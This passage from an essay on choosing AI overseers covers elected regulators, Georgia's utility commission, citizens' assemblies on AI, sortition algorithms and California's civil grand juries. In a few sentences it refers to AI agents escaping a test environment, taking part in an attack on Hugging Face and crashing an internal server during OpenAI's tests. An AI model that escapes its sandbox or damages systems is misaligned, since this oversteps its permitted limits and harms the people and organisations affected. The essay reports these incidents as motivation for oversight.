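States that elect regulators may also differ from other states in ways that affect electricity prices. Suppose a state has big rivers that provide cheap hydroelectric power, and its voters happen to like electing officials. Its electricity would be cheap even if the governor appointed every commissioner. Someone who compared it with a state that burned imported oil could easily credit elections for low prices that were due to hydroelectric power.

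This is a problem for the electricity studies, because states with access to cheaper ways of generating power have been more likely to elect their regulators. Researchers can adjust for fuel costs, income and other differences they have measured, but not for those they have failed to notice. The problem is especially serious for Besley and Coate's comparison because none of their 40 states changed its method, so they could not compare prices before and after a change. Somewhat reassuringly, later work that tried to correct for the reasons states choose election still found lower prices under elected regulators.

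*Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley 2013) avoids the problem more neatly by studying the city treasurers who manage municipal debt in California. In a raw comparison of 352 cities, those that elected their treasurers had borrowing costs 25% higher than those that appointed them, according to Chicago Policy Review's *IOU*. But cities that elect treasurers might have had worse finances to begin with.

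California's cities can hold referendums on whether to start appointing their treasurer, and Whalley focused on the close ones. A city where 51% voted for the change is probably very similar to one where 49% did, but only the first switched to an appointed treasurer. If their borrowing costs then diverge, the switch is the most likely reason. Whalley's final estimate was that appointment cut borrowing costs by 19–31%. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 13–23%, which would have saved Californian cities more than $20 million a year. Whalley attributed most of the saving to appointed treasurers replacing expensive debt with cheaper loans.

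Whalley's method gives much better evidence of cause and effect, though strictly only for cities where opinion was evenly divided. His result does not contradict Besley and Coate's. Customers and companies have conflicting interests in electricity prices, and election gives regulators a reason to side with customers. With municipal debt, everyone in the city wants to pay less interest. The difficulty is finding a treasurer who knows how to achieve that, and few residents would notice if theirs failed to refinance a bond.

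AI oversight includes both kinds of work. Deciding how much risk a company may impose on its neighbours is like the electricity case, because the company and the public want different things. Checking whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound is more like managing debt, and an election is a poor way to find someone who can do it.

### Georgia's voters and the data centres

Georgia's elected Public Service Commission is a recent example that involves AI indirectly. It regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company, and rules on the power plants the company wants to build for data centres, but it has no authority over the AI models that run in them.

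The five commissioners, all Republicans, attracted little attention until they approved six rate increases in three years. The increases added $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*, 2026). In November 2025, voters replaced two of the commissioners with Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson. They might have acted sooner, but a federal judge had delayed the commission's elections three years earlier (Axios, *2025 elections*, 2025). The dispute was over whether electing commissioners statewide diluted the votes of Black residents, so even a state with a reliable electoral roll can have trouble deciding which voters should elect which commissioners.

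Days before the new members took office, the old commission unanimously approved 10 gigawatts of new power sources, about 90% of it to meet expected demand from data centres. NRDC, an environmental campaign group, said in its statement *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers* that the commission's staff had at first recommended approving only about 3 gigawatts, with more to follow if data-centre companies made firm commitments. Voters had punished the commission for its past decisions but could not stop it from making this one, which will probably have effects for decades.

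In August 2026, Georgia Power announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data centre in Savannah that would need an estimated 3,200 megawatts. The company promised that the deal would put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical bill. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator* (2026) explained that bills would rise by less than they otherwise would, not that they would fall. Residents could not check the figure because the published contract was heavily redacted, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*.

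Hubbard won again in November 2026, and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, took an open seat, so Democrats will have a majority from January. Outside groups had spent more than $5 million on the two races. More than $3 million came from industry-friendly groups that backed Edwards's opponent, while climate groups raised over $2 million for the Democrats. Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills over the summer, perhaps with the election in mind. Hubbard plans hearings on why bills are so high, though customers may not pay less for some time.

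Georgia's voters could remove overseers whose record they disliked, a chance ICANN's voters never had. They could judge commissioners by their electricity bills without understanding demand forecasts, but bills are a rough guide because they also depend on fuel prices and on power plants that earlier commissioners approved. Electing commissioners also didn't stop people from moving between regulation and industry. Tricia Pridemore, the Republican whose seat Edwards won, had given it up to run for Congress, and Sanders reports that she now works for a company that builds data centres.

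### Who can win an election?

Everyone in Georgia has an equal vote for commissioner, but few have much chance of becoming one. The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997) that this is true of elections in general, however fair the rules. Voters need some reason to prefer one person to another, so a candidate must have a quality that voters value and most other people lack. Campaigns add to the effect because becoming known costs money, and people who are already prominent start ahead. Manin concluded that election is both democratic and aristocratic, because all citizens have the same say in who rules but the winners are people whom voters see as superior in some way. A lottery, the usual alternative in ancient Athens, has no such bias.

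On Manin's account, the rich do not always win, because voters decide which qualities count and may prefer honesty or a record of standing up to companies. But elections still do not give people of equal talent the equal prospects that fair equality of opportunity requires, because fame, contacts and confidence in public depend partly on where someone started. If the hospital auditor who taught herself statistics had lived in North America in 2000, she would have needed 214 endorsements to stand for ICANN's board without the committee's help, and ICANN would not have given her the members' email addresses. Auerbach was already well known among the people likely to sign up.

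Evidence from Sweden is more encouraging. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues studied the country's local politicians and members of parliament, using records that cover the whole population. For men, the records include results from military service tests, which most took at about 18. These measured reasoning ability and, through an interview with a psychologist, capacity for leadership. The politicians scored clearly higher than the population on both. They also tended to outscore their own brothers, so family privilege alone does not explain the difference. Yet their parents had much the same spread of incomes and occupations as the rest of the population.

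This fits part of Manin's argument, since the people who won office did stand out. It also suggests that elected officials can stand out for ability without coming mainly from the upper classes, which the selectors of the UN panel and Anthropic's trust do not seem to have achieved. However, Sweden's political system helped produce this result. Parties look for candidates and decide where to place them on their lists, and most voters choose mainly between parties. Local councils also have thousands of seats, most of them part-time, so a nurse or an electrician can start in politics without giving up her job. An AI safety board with five seats and no parties would lack these supports, so something else would have to find candidates and make them known. In ICANN's case, large companies, a government ministry and a news website did this.

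### What an election for AI overseers would need

An election needs a defined electorate and a way to verify its members. Countries and American states already have both, but an AI company would have to create them, and a roll of its users would leave out everyone else. If the company let anyone in the world register, it would find voters harder to verify than ICANN did, because AI agents can now open accounts and fill in applications by the thousand. The companies under oversight would also have the money and motive to mobilise voters, as Katoh's supporters did.

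Voters also have to see results. When a good safety board prevents a disaster, the public may notice only that a useful product came out late, and a careless board that is lucky for years may look just the same. Voters would learn which they had only after something went wrong, which for some dangers would be too late. Publishing near misses would help. If companies had to report every case in which an agent escaped a test environment, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, voters could at least ask their overseers what they had done about it.

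Even with good information, most voters will not have time to study safety evaluations, so they need somebody they trust to tell good oversight from bad. In ordinary politics, parties, journalists and rival candidates help voters judge officials, with mixed success. They would find it easier to explain why a commissioner raised electricity prices than why a board accepted one test of a model's behaviour and rejected another. Elections therefore look most promising for officials whose decisions people can feel and compare, such as where data centres may be built and who pays for their power. Voters electing a board to decide whether a model is safe enough to release would know little about the candidates except their reputations, and would mostly be choosing between the same well-known experts a selection committee would have considered.

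## Citizens' assemblies on AI: residents chosen by lottery

A lottery can seat people who have neither the name recognition that helps in elections nor the credentials that help in getting onto expert panels. Its best-known use in policymaking today is the citizens' assembly. According to DemocracyNext, which promotes such bodies, the OECD had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning.

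Assemblies on AI are newer, but several groups want more of them. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national one, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers want Britain to set up a permanent one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

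### Snohomish County, from the letters to the council

Snohomish County, in Washington State, has about 870,000 residents. In 2025 journalists used public records to show that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that a county councillor, Nate Nehring, read the stories and sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

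Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. From the volunteers, it drew 40 people who together resembled the county in age, gender, race and place of residence. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* identifies the selection software as Panel. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 of the 40 turned up on the first day and 29 finished, but New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a November online event, describes all 40 as deliberating.

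Members met for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026. The organisers provided childcare and paid each member $500, or about $12.50 an hour. That is below Washington's minimum wage, but members of the UN panel are unpaid. The hospital auditor who taught herself statistics could have got a seat without a degree, a reference or a campaign, provided she received a letter, was drawn in the lottery and had three weekends free.

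Members spent most of the first weekend learning. The speakers included AI specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, a city councillor who also works for the computer company Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. Al Hleileh, the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that helps local governments buy things, also spoke. He was impressed that members wanted to know who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit, a question he seldom hears from people in government technology. His company sponsored the article that quotes him, so his praise is not independent evidence of the discussion's quality.

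No county employee spoke to the assembly, because the county executive kept staff away to protect its independence. Several members complained that they were writing rules for people they could not question. They did receive a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers, and some were surprised by how long it was.

Other complaints were about scope. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, and said the facilitators kept steering the group back to its official question. Civic Genius replied, reasonably, that it had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the final report as an appendix. Whoever sets the question has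 a good deal of power over an assembly's conclusions, even if every volunteer has a fair chance of a seat.

On the last weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI. If an algorithm's result harmed a resident, an employee would have to check it by hand and offer an appeal. Members also proposed a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk and plan audits.

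The high threshold prevented a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also favoured recommendations that are hard to object to. One that passed with over 95% was that the county should "consider the current and future budget implications". A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported that members presented their report on 8 July and that the council formally recognised their work. Jared Mead, another councillor, hoped to pass as many of the recommendations as possible but doubted that the council could adopt them all. There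 seem to be no reports since then of a vote to adopt any of them.

Nobody can hold the 29 members accountable if their advice turns out badly, because they have no office to lose. This is a minor problem while the assembly only advises, because councillors make the decisions and voters can remove them. It would be serious if the assembly's recommendations were binding.

### Assemblies in Switzerland and Ireland, and one for Meta

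An assembly can also run without government backing, but it is then unclear who should receive its recommendations. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. They made 20 proposals, including a new federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the results a "working basis" for further discussion and does not mention any authority committing to respond to them.

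One of the Swiss proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions such as EPFL, which had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main lecturer. This doesn't show that EPFL steered the members, who may well have arrived with the same view. In a survey beforehand, 57% of 734 residents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, an organiser with nothing to gain from the proposals would have avoided doubts about its influence.

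In a smaller Irish example, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry convened a jury of 24 residents from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The jury made 25 recommendations and wanted strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

In 2023 Meta commissioned a similar exercise, an online forum on AI chatbots run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, and could behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. The forum was far larger than the assemblies in Snohomish or Lausanne. However, Meta decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, and no elected council acted as an intermediary between the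 participants and the company. A company can learn a lot from such a forum about what people will tolerate, but the forum does not oversee the company.

### How the draw works

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually hold two random draws, because most people who receive an invitation ignore it and those who accept are not typical. They first invite a large random sample, then draw the members from the volunteers, using quotas to make the group resemble the population.

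Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people, 400 of them graduates, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates accept. If the organisers drew ten members from these volunteers without quotas, each volunteer would have a 10% chance of selection, and on average eight members would be graduates. To match the population, the organisers instead reserve four seats for graduates and six for non-graduates.

| | Invited | Volunteered | Seats | Chance for a volunteer | Chance for an invited person |
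|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 400 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 1% |
| Non-graduates | 600 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 1% |

A non-graduate who volunteers is now six times as likely to get a seat as a graduate who volunteers. A graduate might call this unfair, since both offered to do the same work, but the quota makes up for graduates accepting the invitation more often. Across everyone who received a letter, each group has the same average chance of a seat, 1%, though anyone who throws the letter away has no chance.

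Quotas can't correct for differences between volunteers and the rest of their group. Only one in 30 of the invited non-graduates accepted, and those 20 people may be unusually interested in AI, worried about it or free at weekends. The six who get seats will have the right level of schooling, but they may not share the opinions of the 580 who didn't accept.

In Switzerland, EPFL wrote to 7,000 people. About 10% answered its questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. Graduates made up 44.0% of those who answered and 49.2% of those available, but 37.5% of the final 40, because EPFL adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population. It had no target for voting habits or familiarity with AI. The members voted regularly, and EPFL suspected that the technical subject had put off people who did not feel familiar with AI.

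### Making the volunteers' chances as equal as possible

With only one quota, equal treatment determines each volunteer's chance of selection. If eighty graduates share four seats, each has a 5% chance. Real assemblies have quotas for age, sex, education, district and more at once. A medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 upper and lower limits, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). Some volunteers then fit into very few of the possible panels, and a careless selection method may leave them with almost no chance of being chosen.

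Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021) with an algorithm that chooses between whole panels instead of filling one seat at a time. It considers only panels that meet every quota and gives each a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel using those probabilities. There are too many possible panels to list, so the software searches for ones that would make the chances fairer and stops when there are none left to add. Organisers had used the algorithm for more than 40 assemblies when the paper came out.

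A small example shows what the algorithm does and what it leaves undecided. Suppose a panel has two seats, and the quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person under 40 and one over 40. Six people volunteer. Ana and Ben are younger graduates, Carl and Dora are older non-graduates, Eve is an older graduate, and Femi is a younger non-graduate. Five pairs meet both quotas, and Eve and Femi can serve only with each other. The table gives three ways of setting the probabilities.

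| Possible panel | Equal chances, few panels | Every panel equally likely | Equal chances, as random as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ana and Dora | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ben and Carl | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ben and Dora | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Eve and Femi | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

If every panel is equally likely, Eve and Femi each have a 20% chance of being chosen, and the other four each have a 40% chance. Flanigan and her co-authors would give all six a one-in-three chance. They could do so with only three panels, as in the first set of probabilities, but Ana would then never serve with Dora. This would result only from which panels the software happened to find, not from any requirement of fairness.

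De Azevedo and Gölz, who was also one of Flanigan's co-authors, tried to remove such accidents. The simplest version of their method makes every valid panel equally likely. This gives the same result as drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, which would take far too long in practice. Their software was fast enough to work on 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries. The first version makes the volunteers' chances less equal than Flanigan's method does, but a second version keeps the chances equal and makes everything else as random as possible, as in the last set of probabilities.

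The extra randomness makes the panel harder to predict, so it is harder to bribe members in advance. It also helps groups for which nobody set a quota. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, their panels were more likely than the older method's to meet those quotas by chance. This matters for an assembly on AI, which will never have quotas for everyone with a special stake in the subject, such as translators who are losing work to AI.

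Even when the lottery draws a representative group, dropouts can make it less representative before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates, perhaps because a sick child or an extra shift is harder for them to work around. Organisers often choose substitutes in advance, but they must do so before knowing who will drop out. Assos and colleagues used records of past dropouts to predict who was likely to leave, and chose the substitutes who could best restore the quotas. In tests on real data, this gave better representation with fewer substitutes. In Snohomish, where more than a quarter of the 40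 members didn't finish, the final group may have been less representative than the original draw.

### What members learn, and how anyone would know

A lottery does not screen for competence, so members have to learn what they need after they are chosen. There is good evidence that they do. In 1994, about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime, and Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell compared their answers to a questionnaire before and after. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), they reported that participants knew more facts about crime and politics by the end and had changed their minds on several questions, including becoming less confident that prison was the solution.

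The evidence from assemblies on AI is more limited. The Swiss members reported a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view of AI by the end. But EPFL had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence they heard, the discussion or simply enjoying the event changed their minds. The evidence from Snohomish is anecdotal. Hillary Moralez arrived wanting to stop the county using AI altogether and came to think it could help with translation, while a software engineer who had wanted the county to get the most out of AI began to think more about its social effects. Mead said the members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. That is plausible after 40 hours of study, though the difference may be due as much to councillors' limited knowledge of AI as to the assembly.

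Two British juries, described by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), came closer to a real decision about AI. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. Jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their results. They preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In the other two, recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

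The jurors had sensible reasons for treating the cases differently. A patient with a stroke mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to show that the system was biased. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume. Engineers could not have settled how much explanations matter by testing the systems, because the question concerns what people should want from them.

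Still, this kind of study can't show that the jurors were right. Nobody knows the correct answer to how much accuracy an explanation is worth, and two groups of 18 are too small to show with much confidence what a whole country would think after five days of study. The jurors also took the accuracy of each system as given. In a real hospital, doctors may want explanations because they doubt the advertised accuracy, and a jury that accepted a company's figures would overlook that reason. Estlund's standard for democratic procedures was that they should do better than chance. Assemblies likely meet it on questions of value, since the evidence shows that ordinary people can learn the facts and give reasons suited to the case. Whether they could find a flaw in a safety test when the company wanted them to miss it remains untested by this evidence.

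In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred 5%. Choosing a limit involves both values and technical matters. Members were as entitled as anyone to say how many errors residents should put up with. But a single limit for every system makes little sense, because a mistake in a training video matters less than one in an emergency call. An expert could have pointed this out without telling members what to value.

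### Would everyone else accept the result?

In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2020, about three quarters or more of respondents in France, Germany, Britain and the United States thought it important for their government to create citizens' assemblies. However, Pew described assemblies that make recommendations, which are easy to support because a government can ignore their advice.

In *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected through Sortition* (2023), Jean-Benoit Pilet, Damien Bol and colleagues found that support for assemblies in 15 Western European countries was highest among people who had less education, felt less competent in politics or distrusted elites. Expert panels are least likely to include these people, so the finding is encouraging. But support also depended on whether people expected an assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted. Someone who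 fears losing her job to AI may stop supporting an assembly if it recommends more automation.

When EPFL asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, and 27% did not know. That suggests little demand to replace elected governments, at least in a country where people trust theirs. None of these surveys tested the hardest case, in which an assembly makes a binding decision about AI and people who disagree must accept it.

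### Lafont's objection: why defer to strangers?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks the public should not have to accept an assembly's decisions, even if they were happy to do so. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving such bodies binding power would require everyone else to defer to them blindly.

She argues that members resemble the public when they arrive but may leave with quite different opinions after days of hearing evidence. If the assembly then disagrees with the public, its members can no longer claim to speak for people like themselves. They can only say that they have thought about it more. The rest of the public did not choose them, cannot remove them and has not heard what they heard. In a small way, the members have become experts, so Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", applies to them too.

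One reply is that people defer to others all the time. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have argued that nobody can study every issue, so citizens need to decide whom to trust, and that an assembly is a good candidate because its members have no careers or donors to protect. Lafont answers that assembly members usually disagree among themselves. A person who would have sided with the minority has no obvious reason to trust the majority. Publishing the reasons on both sides would help her, as would a high threshold like the one in Snohomish, but she would still have to take a lot on trust.

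Ireland found a better answer by leaving the decision to the voters. A citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. Voters could use the assembly's work to make up their minds or ignore it. A referendum could also make sense for a lasting principle about AI, such as whether the state may let AI decide criminal cases, but it would be absurd to hold one on every AI model.

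Lafont's objection is much weaker against assemblies that only advise. She would like citizens to use assemblies to challenge prevailing opinion or draw attention to problems that politicians neglect. An advisory assembly faces the opposite danger, that those in power defer to it too little. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on the climate "without filter", then rejected three of them, and his government weakened many others.

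Some advocates want assemblies to do more than advise. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly representing all of humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments, to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Finding members would be easier than running a world election. The organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate change had no world electoral roll, so they picked 100 places at random, weighted by population, and had local groups recruit candidates there. But Lafont's objection would be strongest against such an assembly, because several billion people would have to trust a group that might include no one from their own country, and no legislature above it could correct its mistakes.

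### Values beforehand, review afterwards

A proposal from August 2026 would give assemblies a narrower role. It separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance. Assemblies would state what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would choose the emergency response within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance. Assemblies would then judge whether institutions had acted properly.

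One reason to leave emergencies to others is that assemblies are slow. OpenAI resumed its tests three days after its agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026. The Snohomish assembly took five weeks from its first session to its last, after months of preparation. On that timetable, an assembly that first met on the day of the crash would have finished around 9 August, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Diagnosing the problem also takes specialised knowledge, and telling dozens of people about an unrepaired security flaw could help someone exploit it.

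An assembly could instead have considered the underlying question a year earlier: whether a company may resume a security test after its agents have damaged something but before it knows why. Members would not have needed to read code to answer that, and they could have taken several weekends over it. Officials who then had to act in an afternoon would have known what risks the public was willing to accept.

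This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if the values are specific enough to guide decisions. In Snohomish, the one recommendation with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. An official could defend almost any purchase under that rule. A limit on error rates is cruder, but a reviewer can check whether the county kept to it. Assemblies would therefore have to work through particular cases, with specialists to explain what a given limit would mean in practice. They would also have to meet again every few years, because a limit set for one generation of models may make no sense for the next.

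Randomly chosen citizens are in some ways well suited to reviewing conduct afterwards. They have no past decisions to defend and no reason to expect a job at the company, though it could offer them one. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle once the company has fixed the flaw. Their main handicap would be hindsight, which makes a reasonable risk that failed look worse than a reckless one that succeeded. They should therefore also review some decisions that turned out well.

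A review also needs information that the people under review may not want to give. The members in Snohomish could not even question the county's own staff, and an AI company would have more to hide and better lawyers. An assembly that relied on a company's own account of its conduct would be a weak check, so it would need a legal right to see documents and question witnesses, like the one California gives its civil grand juries.

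## Randomly chosen citizens as a check on officials: California's civil grand juries

The assemblies on AI in Snohomish and Lausanne could only advise. Some philosophers want to give people chosen by lottery real power, either to make laws in place of elected politicians or to judge whether officials have behaved properly. No country has replaced its elected legislature with one chosen by lottery, but California has long let ordinary residents investigate their local officials.

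### Guerrero's case for replacing elections

Guerrero's argument begins with the complexity of modern policy. A voter who spent her evenings studying drug patents would have almost no effect on who won an election, so it is rational for her not to bother. But then she can't tell whether her representative handled drug patents well. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) argues that voters' ignorance is more likely to free politicians from scrutiny and make them easy for organised interests to capture, though he accepts that politicians might instead give ignorant voters the bad policies they ask for. In an essay excerpted in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), he argues that powerful interests also influence who can win, so that only people congenial to them get into office and stay there.

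He would therefore abolish elections. The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014) quotes his plan, which would replace the general legislature with many single-issue ones, each covering a subject such as agriculture or health care. Each would have 300 members, drawn by lot from all adult citizens. They would serve three years, with 100 replaced each year. Because members would not campaign, they would have no donors to favor.

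### What is lost without re-election

Landa and Pevnick reply in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020) that a lottery also removes the fear of losing the next election. An elected politician may lose her seat if she does too many favours for a company, but someone drawn by lot will leave at the end of her term however she behaves. She therefore has less to lose by helping a company known to give former legislators good jobs. Guerrero suggests measures to prevent such rewards, but the reviewer of his 2024 book (*Lottocracy*, Boston Review) sees no reason why they couldn't work equally well for elected politicians.

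Many historical lotteries came with severe penalties for bad members. Landa and Pevnick object that the people willing to serve under such threats would probably differ from those who declined. Those who agreed might be bolder or fonder of fame, for example, so the members would no longer resemble the public. A law could force people to serve, but Landa and Pevnick think this would restrict freedom too much.

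They also see no good term length. Members who serve briefly must rely on permanent officials for information, and officials who dislike a policy can delay it until the next group arrives. Members who serve for years have time to form profitable relationships with lobbyists. Giving members less power would make them less worth corrupting, but they would also achieve less.

Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, also doubts that lotteries would produce better policy. According to Equality by Lot's *Umbers* (2019), a critical summary on a blog that favours lotteries, he thinks lobbyists would very easily sway inexperienced members, while elections give officials a reason "to perform at least minimally competently". Umbers, Landa and Pevnick all warn against judging a powerful body by the good behaviour of advisory ones, which few people have a reason to corrupt, and this warning also applies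 to Snohomish's assembly.

The prospect of re-election restrains politicians only if voters notice what they do, and Guerrero doubts that voters do. Landa and Pevnick answer that voters can judge results, such as the state of the economy, without following the details of policy. This answer works well for electricity prices but less well for AI safety, where voters may see nothing until something goes badly wrong. Choosing AI overseers by lot instead of by election would therefore lose less accountability than choosing most other officials that way. The worry about job offers is more serious, because AI companies can afford to make generous ones.

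### Bagg: give the lottery a narrower job

The political theorist Samuel Bagg agrees with the critics about legislatures, but argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that reformers have mostly given randomly chosen citizens the wrong job.

Law-making has no fixed agenda, and each law affects others, so even a gifted newcomer would need years of training. Somebody would have to provide that training and frame the choices, and every lobby would try to influence them. Single-issue legislatures do not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to divide money between farms and hospitals, probably behind the scenes.

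Bagg would instead ask citizens whether a particular official favoured a private interest at the public's expense. The law would fix the standard in advance, and each side would have its own advocate, so jurors would not depend on a supposedly neutral guide. Within days, they could learn enough to decide. For example, people may not know which kind of auction for broadcasting rights would raise the most money, but they can be sure that bidders should not bribe the auctioneer.

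Randomly chosen citizens also have some protection against capture that career officials lack. Companies cannot influence who gets picked, and jurors have no career in government to advance. Jurors are less likely to share the political class's blind spots. Someone could still bribe or threaten them, but Bagg thinks the authorities can detect this more easily than an unspoken understanding about a future job.

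Bagg's proposed citizen oversight juries would sit for a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory. An outside group could bring a case, or the law could require a jury for certain decisions, such as approving a very large merger. Depending on the case, jurors could overturn a decision or refer it to judges or experts. He worries most that another body with veto power would block useful reforms.

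This largely answers Landa and Pevnick's objection. A company could still hint at jobs for jurors, but it would have only a few weeks to win over a majority of people it had never met. The jurors would not face re-election, but neither do trial jurors. Courts keep trial jurors in check by controlling the procedure and hearing appeals.

### How a civil grand jury works

Each of California's 58 counties must have a grand jury that can investigate local government. *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017* (Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley, 2020) explains that most have 19 members, while Los Angeles has 23 and the smallest counties may have 11. People who want to serve usually apply. They must be US citizens aged 18 or over who have lived in the county for a year, speak enough English, and have "ordinary intelligence", sound judgement and fair character. Judges or court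 officials choose a panel from the applicants, considering their skills and where they live, and the court then draws the jury from the panel by lot. The court may also keep a few members from the previous year.

Jurors serve from July to the following June. Orange County tells applicants to expect to work four or five days a week. The jurors choose what to investigate, and the supervising judge cannot direct their inquiries. Each choice requires a supermajority vote, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Civil Grand Jury*. Jurors can inspect public records, take evidence under oath, issue subpoenas and hire experts. It is a crime for them to disclose their deliberations, and their reports do not name the people they interviewed, so an employee can criticise her boss with less fear of the consequences.

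Elected officers and heads of agencies must answer the reports within 60 days, and governing bodies within 90, according to El Dorado County's *Reports and Responses*. They must agree or disagree with each finding and explain any disagreement, according to *Background information for Civil Grand Jury Report* (2018). For each recommendation, they must say whether they have carried it out, will do so by a certain date, need to study it further, or refuse to carry it out, and they must explain any refusal.

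This satisfies much of Bovens's definition of accountability, because officials must explain themselves to people who can question them and publish a judgement. The consequences for officials are mostly political. A grand jury can formally accuse an official of wilful misconduct, which may lead to a trial and removal from office, but it cannot order a sheriff to repair a jail. Adeleye and colleagues consider this the juries' greatest weakness, because on such matters juries "can only warn and advise". Grand jurors can make specialists produce evidence and answer questions, but the specialists still make the decisions.

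### Who serves

Over the ten years that Adeleye and colleagues studied, 221 of Los Angeles County's 230 grand jurors were over 55, and only two were under 45. More recent juries elsewhere look similar. Solano County Superior Court's *2024-2025 Civil Grand Jury Demographics* lists 15 of 19 jurors as retired. In Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, 17 of 19 jurors were white and 13 were at least 65, according to Contra Costa County Superior Court's *2025-2026 Civil Grand Jury Demographics* (2025), although fewer than half of the county's residents are non-Hispanic white.

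Drawing lots does little to correct this because so few people apply. Contra Costa County has more than a million residents, but its Superior Court's *2026-2027 Civil Grand Jury Demographics* lists only 41 candidates, 30 of them aged 65 or over. A fair draw of 19 jurors from that group would include about 14 who were at least 65.

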